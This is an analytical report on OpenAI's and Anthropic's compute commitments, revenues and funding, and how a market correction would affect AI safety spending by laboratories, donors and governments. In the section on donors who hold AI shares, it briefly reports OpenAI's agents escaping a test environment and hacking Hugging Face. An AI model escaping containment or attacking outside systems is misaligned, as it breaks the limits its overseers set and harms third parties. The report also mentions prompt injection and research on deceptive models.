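The value of compute providers' long contracts depends on whether their customers can pay, and two AI laboratories signed most of the largest ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) attributes $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Some contracts are counted at the buyer's maximum possible spending, so the final payments could be smaller. But the two laboratories together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so to pay for all the compute they have ordered, they will have to earn much more or keep finding investors.

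### How a laboratory pays for compute

AI laboratories charge customers by subscription or by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. If this revenue doesn't cover its costs, a laboratory can sell shares, borrow, or accept investment from its suppliers.

Much of the borrowing appears in other companies' accounts. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The owners of the chips and buildings borrow to pay for them, and lenders agree because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Anthropic has little ordinary debt, but it owes fixed payments for years, which is a similar burden.

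### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which is more expensive than compute under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

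Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year made its finances look much worse than they were. The company had issued convertible notes, and accounting rules count a rise in the value of the shares that noteholders can claim as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

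Anthropic raised nearly as much again in November. It received $91.6 billion from its stock market listing, before costs, and another $26.0 billion by selling non-voting shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January, and another $40 billion in 2027. It had expected annualised revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of 2026, but the current figure is about $50 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) partly attributes the shortfall to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model.

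Even the $50 billion is partly a forecast, because OpenAI calculates it by adding subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
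| Cash flow after investment | +$3.4 billion in the first half of 2026 | About −$45 billion expected in 2026 |
| Money available | $146.6 billion in September, including a credit line, plus $117.6 billion raised in November | About $130 billion, according to one unnamed source |

OpenAI's revenue therefore covered only about 43% of its operating costs in the third quarter. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report of a similar first quarter, with $5.7 billion in revenue and a loss equal to 122% of revenue. If the two quarters' figures are comparable, OpenAI's losses have grown slightly faster than its sales.

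Google depends much less on outside investors. Its parent company, Alphabet, makes more than $100 billion of profit a year, mostly from advertising, and can spend it on AI. In a correction, Google could keep training models even if nobody wanted to buy new shares in an AI company. It might have to borrow more, though, and it would lose a very large customer if the correction ruined Anthropic, a rival that has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.

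### When a supplier is also an investor

Suppose a laboratory earns enough from customers to buy $4 billion of chips a year. Its chipmaker then buys $6 billion of new shares in the laboratory, which spends that money on more of the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and, if the chips cost $4 billion to make, a profit of $6 billion.

But the chipmaker has no more cash than before. It paid $6 billion for the shares and $4 billion to make the chips, and it received $10 billion. In effect, it has exchanged some of its chips for part of the laboratory. The high sales may raise the chipmaker's share price, which makes the next investment easier.

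In a bust, the same arrangement makes sales fall faster than customer demand.

| | Boom | Chipmaker stops investing | Customers also spend 25% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips paid for by the laboratory's customers | $4 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| Chips paid for by the chipmaker's investment | $6 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Chip sales | $10 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |

In the second column, chip sales fall by 60% although people use AI as much as before. The chipmaker may also have to record a loss on its shares in the laboratory.

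Amazon has the same kind of arrangement with Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment site inter.capital. Amazon's investments could pay for at most a third of that spending, so the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

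Suppliers can also help by guaranteeing a laboratory's debts. A company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic owes about $35 billion, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to repay lenders for chips it had already counted as sold.

The demand behind supplier financing can be real. Carmakers lend to their customers, most of whom wanted a car anyway. Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter, enough to cover its $9.9 billion in compute costs without any money from suppliers. Some of those customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, but the revenue is still good evidence that suppliers did not create most of Anthropic's demand.

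The defence is weaker for OpenAI, whose customers pay for less than half of its costs. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but bought a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Anyone who had counted the full $100 billion as future demand for chips would have been wrong long before the autumn falls. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent also thought they were financing real demand when they lent to their customers in the late 1990s, many of which went bankrupt.

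### What a fall in share prices does

A laboratory worth $1.4 trillion before the investment that raises $30 billion gives its new investors about 2.1% of the company. If its value halves, it has to give them about 4.1% to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would dislike the extra dilution, but it would not ruin the company. The bigger danger for a laboratory that needs the money is that investors refuse to buy shares at any price it is willing to accept.

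A fall in the share price also reduces the value of staff pay. An engineer who expected $200,000 of shares a year may get shares worth $100,000. The laboratory can issue twice as many shares, pay the difference in cash or risk losing the engineer, perhaps to Google. Anthropic's accounts imply that pay in shares cost it about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, about a ninth of what it spent on compute. Replacing those shares with cash could cost more, because the accounts value them at their price when granted, and many employees received theirs when Anthropic was worth far less.

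A laboratory with take-or-pay contracts owes the same minimum payments even if its shares fall. If GPU rents also dropped by 30%, Anthropic would save about $1.5 billion a quarter on compute rented at short notice, once it could renew at the new price. It would still owe the same minimums on its take-or-pay contracts, although that money might buy more compute at the lower prices.

### Lower valuations or lower demand

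Anthropic could handle a large fall in its share price if its customers kept paying. It expects to pay $69.8 billion under its existing commitments in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Its other costs, excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, were about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. At that rate, it would spend about $88 billion in total that year, plus any compute it has not yet committed to.

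| Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2027 | Revenue | Revenue minus $88 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 47% every quarter | $194 billion | +$106 billion |
| Grows, but the growth rate drops by two-thirds each quarter | $82 billion | −$6 billion |
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $68 billion | −$20 billion |
| Averages 30% below the third-quarter level | $47 billion | −$41 billion |

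Cape Fear Advisors calculated the revenue in the first two rows. The surplus in the first row is too high, because Anthropic would need much more compute to serve so many customers. The growth rate fell by about two-thirds between the second and third quarters, so the second row may be less pessimistic than it looks.

If investors halved their valuation of Anthropic and its revenue followed the second row, the company would need $6 billion. It has roughly $264 billion, so it wouldn't have to sell shares. Its suppliers' finances would be a bigger concern. About $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding a building or a loan, or comes with a right to terminate. The neocloud Lambda, for example, must secure a lease on a building or $34.9 billion of its contract ends. Anthropic warned investors that such capacity could be "delayed,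 repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Anthropic could then be short of chips even with plenty of customers and money.

A fall in customer demand would be more dangerous, and it could happen quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only $10.8 billion of contracted service left to provide, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue could also fall while usage grows. If competition cut prices by 40% and customers used 20% more tokens, revenue would fall by 28%.

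Anthropic could cover the $41 billion shortfall in the last row from its savings, but scheduled payments under its main long-term commitments rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that have not started. If customers left and suppliers couldn't get loans, some of the conditional contracts would lapse when Anthropic no longer needed them. However, about $680 billion of its commitments are not conditional and can't be terminated in this way.

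OpenAI is less able to withstand a correction because it needs new money even when its revenue is growing. If it uses $40 billion in 2027 as planned, it will end the year with about $90 billion. If revenue falls $20 billion short of the plan and costs stay the same, it will use $60 billion and have $70 billion left. Another year like that would leave it with about $10 billion. OpenAI's latest forecast may already allow for slower revenue growth, in which case the $60 billion figure is too high. Either way, it could probably survive a year in which investors refused to buy its shares, but several such years would force it to shrink.

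OpenAI's customers may be a little less likely to leave all at once. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and many won't bother to cancel a monthly subscription when a slightly better model appears. Developers can switch faster. Huxiu reports that, by one measure, GPT-6.2 attracted 5.9% of developers' spending on AI models after its release, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

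### What they could cut

Anthropic's most obvious way to save money is to end its short-notice compute rentals, which made up about half of its compute costs in the third quarter. Its two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

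Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. This will save money if demand keeps growing, but if demand falls, the company will have fewer costs it can cut quickly.

Cutting research would save less money than it seems. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, while all its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so most of its chips were probably used for research or other internal work. If it stopped a training run on chips it had reserved for five years, it would still have to pay for them. It could use them to serve customers instead, but that would only help if there were enough demand. Hiring, marketing and staff, including safety teams, are easier to cut, but they cost much less than compute.

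The contracts Anthropic can't easily leave are mostly with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable. Anthropic can end the three cloud contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, but not because it has lost customers.

OpenAI could begin by dropping plans it has not yet signed contracts for. It told investors in February to expect about $600 billion in compute spending and raised that to $856 billion by July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The exact size of the plan is uncertain, because Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, gave a figure of $750 billion that month for spending up to 2030. OpenAI could also limit free use of ChatGPT or show free users more advertisements. Advertising brings in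 about $3 billion a year, roughly 6% of its revenue.

OpenAI's largest contracts are about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It has not published the cancellation terms of most of its contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether it could cancel more easily than Anthropic. Even if it can't cancel, OpenAI would have some bargaining power. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI and would struggle to find another tenant for $300 billion of compute in a correction, so it might accept lower or later payments rather than let OpenAI go bankrupt.

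### What changed in autumn 2026

Investors became much choosier when AI shares fell, but they did not stop funding laboratories.

| Financing | Earlier plan | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's listing | 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each | Completed, with 980 million sold at $83 in the main offering |
| OpenAI's private share sale | $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion | Target cut to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion; about $11 billion secured |
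| Oracle's fundraising | – | $20 billion raised |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set a price range of $70 to $78 on 10 November, after the first sharp fall in AI shares. Eight days later the company sold more shares at a higher price (Anthropic, 2026). The listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, below the $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion investors had expected in October. But by 4 December its shares had risen 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion. New capital has therefore become cheaper for Anthropic since it listed, even as other AI shares have fallen.

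OpenAI lowered its funding target to $20 billion in October after some investors reduced their commitments during the sell-off, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). It has since given investors more time and postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

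The market fall is at most part of the explanation, because Anthropic raised several times as much in worse conditions. Investors also disliked how quickly OpenAI was spending cash and how little it revealed about its accounts. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an investor in both companies as saying that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". A large investor may limit how much it puts into AI laboratories, and Anthropic had just offered shares that are easier to sell and come with published accounts.

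Suppliers could still raise money for OpenAI's data centres. After raising $20 billion, Oracle said its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This makes OpenAI more likely to get its compute on time, and therefore to have to start paying for it.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes to sell compute, wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for rivals that depend on AI data centres. That was too strong, since in November CoreWeave still expected to borrow fairly cheaply against customer contracts. But if lenders come to doubt OpenAI, its suppliers may have to pay more for loans backed by its contracts, even if their other customers are financially sound.

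## What a correction would do to spending on AI safety

An AI company that runs short of money can lay off safety researchers within weeks, but it may be bound by a compute contract for years. AI companies provide only part of the resources for AI safety, however. Donors fund much of the research outside the companies, and governments run their own testing institutes. A fall in AI shares would affect companies, donors and governments differently.

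### What laboratories spend

No large laboratory appears to publish a yearly total for its safety spending. Such a total would be hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could call the same work safety or product development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) covers how the company allocates its compute, but it isn't a safety budget.

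AI companies could easily spend more on compute for safety research than donors give to AI safety. Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, using 5% of it for safety research would cost about $2 billion a year.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and said new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That would add $1 billion to work that would otherwise cost $5 billion. This spending falls automatically when a laboratory trains less, so a drop wouldn't necessarily mean it had become less careful.

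### What donors give

The figures for donors are better. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small grant-making platform, lists 13 funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Shares in OpenAI |
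| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, excluding large AI companies and their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Eight other funders | $62 million | $238 million | Various |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

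Many of these figures are estimates, and the total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Even so, donors will probably spend about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The whole $1.85 billion would have covered less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter.

More than half of spending on AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and training new people. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

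The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, is harder to assess. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list. The programme covers independent model testing, basic safety research and protection against biological threats. Fortune (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, would run the programme. Researchers who want to criticise OpenAI may therefore hesitate to rely on the foundation's money, even in good times.

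### Donors who hold AI shares

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) argues from this case that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

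That applies more to the money donors expect than to the money they spend now. Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Facebook shares. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

But a Facebook fortune offers only partial protection. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. That July, Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving to global health charities for the year from $500 million to $350 million. Meta now spends heavily on AI, so its shares would probably fall in a correction too. Coefficient Giving has begun to find other donors. Berger, its chief executive, reported that these donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to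 all causes in 2025.

Much more philanthropic money is expected. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% in a year would amount to $37 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

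Most of the $37 billion will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. If 5% went to AI safety, that would equal the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026. If the shares then lost half their value, the new money would fall to about $0.9 billion a year, which would still be a large addition. But donors may also give away a smaller percentage when they feel poorer. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so the size of their gifts will depend on prices then.

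Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. It has ruled out spending the money on lobbying or political donations but has said little about who will receive it, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). The fund may do nothing for safety, so it can't yet be counted as safety spending.

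Of the large funders, the OpenAI Foundation depends most directly on a laboratory's shares. A lower valuation alone would not necessarily force it to cut its grants, because $1 billion a year would be only 1% of a $100 billion stake. But the foundation would have trouble selling its shares, because OpenAI is still private and has struggled this autumn to sell new shares to the same investors the foundation would need as buyers.

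For now, donors' money may not be the main limit on safety work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but rely on very few people to choose projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage of grantmakers, but if it is real, donors could lose some of their expected wealth before having to turn down good projects.

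A correction would hurt safety organisations more if they had already hired people expecting new money. Coefficient Giving says it is building up the field now partly so that organisations are ready for a possible wave of donations. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety work, grew from six employees to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. If the donations don't arrive, groups like these may have to lay off people who left secure jobs to join them.

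### Government institutes

Government budgets depend more on elections and ministers' priorities than on share prices. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million in initial funding. The American institute started with about $10 million for 2024. In 2025 both governments removed "Safety" from their institutes' names, although investors were still enthusiastic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a wider shift in American federal policy towards deregulation.

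A correction might even help these institutes keep their staff. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the British and American institutes had found this difficult. Civil service salaries would compare less badly with pay at a laboratory if the laboratory's shares had halved. But a correction that caused a recession would reduce tax revenue and might lead governments to cut research of all kinds.

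Some public programmes also rely on AI companies. The British institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for safety research, includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Nvidia has promised compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If Nvidia measures that promise in dollars, falling GPU prices would give researchers more computing time, provided the company delivered the compute.

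### What happened when FTX collapsed

AI safety groups have suddenly lost a major donor before. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable arm had launched the Future Fund that February and planned to give at least $100 million in the first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

The FTX Future Fund made 262 grants worth $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. When FTX failed, the fund's whole team resigned and said the fund probably could not honour its promises. Longterm Wiki puts the unpaid grants at about $160 million, which looks too high because the fund had reported committing roughly that much in total by September and had already paid part of it.

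Groups that had already received their money could also lose it. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover recent gifts for its creditors, and FTX's estate reached a settlement to recover $22.5 million from charitable recipients, according to Longterm Wiki. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* reports that one safety group, the Alignment Research Center, voluntarily returned $1.25 million, and that the estate investigated $6.5 million that FTX had paid to another, the Center for AI Safety. The wiki's own check could not confirm these two cases from the source it cited, so they are less certain than the settlement.

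Other donors filled part of the gap. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it warned in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that it would have to raise its standards and fund a smaller percentage of the projects it considered. It then paused most new grants for work on the long-term future and resumed them in January 2023 with higher standards.

Open Philanthropy also made special arrangements for people who had lost funding, which it announced in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*. It gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers. This figure covers only a small part of the rescue funding, because Open Philanthropy recorded its grants to affected organisations separately.

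The field as a whole recovered quickly, but this did little to help researchers who had needed a salary in December 2022 and had since taken other jobs. By 2024 Open Philanthropy was committing $168 million a year to technical safety and related work, about five times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety.

FTX had also bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic kept the cash after FTX collapsed, and the estate sold the shares to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Nonprofits still waiting for their next grant instalment from FTX could lose that money.

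An AI correction would probably be less abrupt than FTX's collapse. Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, which gave creditors a strong reason to pursue old donations. A charity that sells honestly donated Anthropic shares can normally keep the money even if the price later collapses. But a correction could hurt many donors at once, including those best placed to rescue other donors' grantees. This nearly happened after FTX collapsed, because Meta's shares had already fallen by the time Open Philanthropy had to decide how much of the funding gap to fill.

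### Would laboratories cut safety first?

Safety research rarely brings in revenue directly, so managers under pressure may see it as an easy saving. Some evidence comes from 2022, when the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from around 30 people to seven that October, then dismissed the rest in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job losses. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk took over.

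These teams worked mainly on fairness and harm to users, not on keeping control of very capable systems, and Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI. That makes them imperfect comparisons for the safety teams at OpenAI or Anthropic.

AI laboratories have also weakened their safety commitments when money was plentiful. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if its models became too capable for its safeguards, although its revenue was growing very fast. Competition seems to have been enough to cause these retreats without a financial crisis.

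A correction could still make matters worse at a laboratory that needs money. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused in August after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had plenty of cash at the time, but another pause would be harder to accept if the company needed revenue from the delayed model to pay for the next quarter's compute.

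Customer demand gives safety spending some protection, because businesses want models that follow instructions and resist manipulation. Fortune describes this at Anthropic under the heading "Safety leads to sales". A laboratory has a commercial reason to keep working on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Research on whether a model in 2029 might deceive its developers is more vulnerable to cuts, because few customers will pay for it.

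Shareholders might also demand cuts. In June, Straight Arrow News predicted in *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* that a listing would force Anthropic either to put shareholders ahead of its mission or to give its founders extra votes. Anthropic gave the founders a special class of shares, and Mowshowitz expects them to control the company for a long time, so ordinary shareholders can't easily replace them if the share price falls.

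However, Mowshowitz also found that, in its listing documents, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company told investors that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. Managers who believe that are unlikely to slow down voluntarily after a fall in revenue.

### Would a correction give researchers more time?

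A correction could help AI safety if it slowed the development of more capable models while safety research continued. Fewer orders for data centres would leave laboratories with less new compute from about 2027 or 2028, which might delay larger training runs.

The slowdown might not come for a long time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the bottom of that year's fall in technology shares, and Microsoft agreed to invest billions more in the company two months later. Investors can abandon technology in general and still fund the part they find most promising. In an AI correction, they would be abandoning AI itself, so the effect on laboratories should be larger.

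Take-or-pay contracts could even speed up research for a while. Suppose a laboratory uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research. If customers use 30% less and the laboratory can't cancel any capacity, 15% of its chips become idle. It could move them to research, which would then have 30% more compute. A laboratory close to bankruptcy might prefer to sell the spare capacity, but one with Anthropic's savings could afford to use it.

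A correction probably wouldn't make releases more careful either. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 and presented its chatbot Bard, a hurried answer to ChatGPT, less than three weeks later. Companies can cut costs and rush products at the same time, especially if they think a new product will restore their growth. A correction would slow releases mainly if it removed competitors or led the remaining ones to agree on a slower pace.

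Cheaper compute and staff are a more believable benefit. Coefficient Giving pays for larger compute budgets and for higher salaries so that its grantees can compete for talent. Suppose a research group spends $4 million a year on GPUs and $6 million on staff. If GPU rents fall by 30% and pay falls by 10%, it can do the same work for $8.2 million, so its grants could shrink by 18% before it had to do less. If its grants shrank by half, those savings would offset only $1.8 million of the $5 million lost.

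Engineers would also give up less money by leaving an AI company if a correction wiped out most of the value of their unvested shares, though they might have less in savings to live on. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own safety projects, and in September it launched a programme to fund such founders.

A moderate correction might do little harm to independent safety groups if existing donors kept giving. Safety teams inside laboratories would face a greater risk, particularly at OpenAI, which can't cover its costs without investors. The hoped-for slowdown in AI development is too uncertain to count on to make up for lost safety work.

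### Commitments that could outlast a downturn

A fall in share prices would not remove AI companies' legal duties on safety. Before the EU's new powers took effect, Founders Pledge described the EU's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced AI, starting on 2 August 2026. The office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A California law also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Neither the EU nor the California rules set how much a company must spend on safety, and governments could weaken them to help a struggling industry.

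Safety frameworks are easier to change. A developer covered by the California law can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the reasons. A company can also remove a major commitment and still have a framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to halt development.

Agreements with outside evaluators may last longer because ending them would save a laboratory almost nothing compared with what it spends on compute. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, including rules on publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. But this is a pilot, so OpenAI could decline to continue it, and evaluators that rely on donations also need their donors to remain solvent through the correction.

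Donors can protect organisations by paying for several years at once. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Money already paid is safer than a promise of later instalments, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered.

An endowment pays for grants from its investments, so a fall in their value can force it to cut grants. A foundation with $1 billion in government bonds could plan to spend $50 million a year through an AI crash, while one with $1 billion in Anthropic shares might have to halve its grants. A charity that receives Anthropic shares could sell them at once and buy bonds. It would miss any further rise in the share price, but it could promise its researchers several years of salary.
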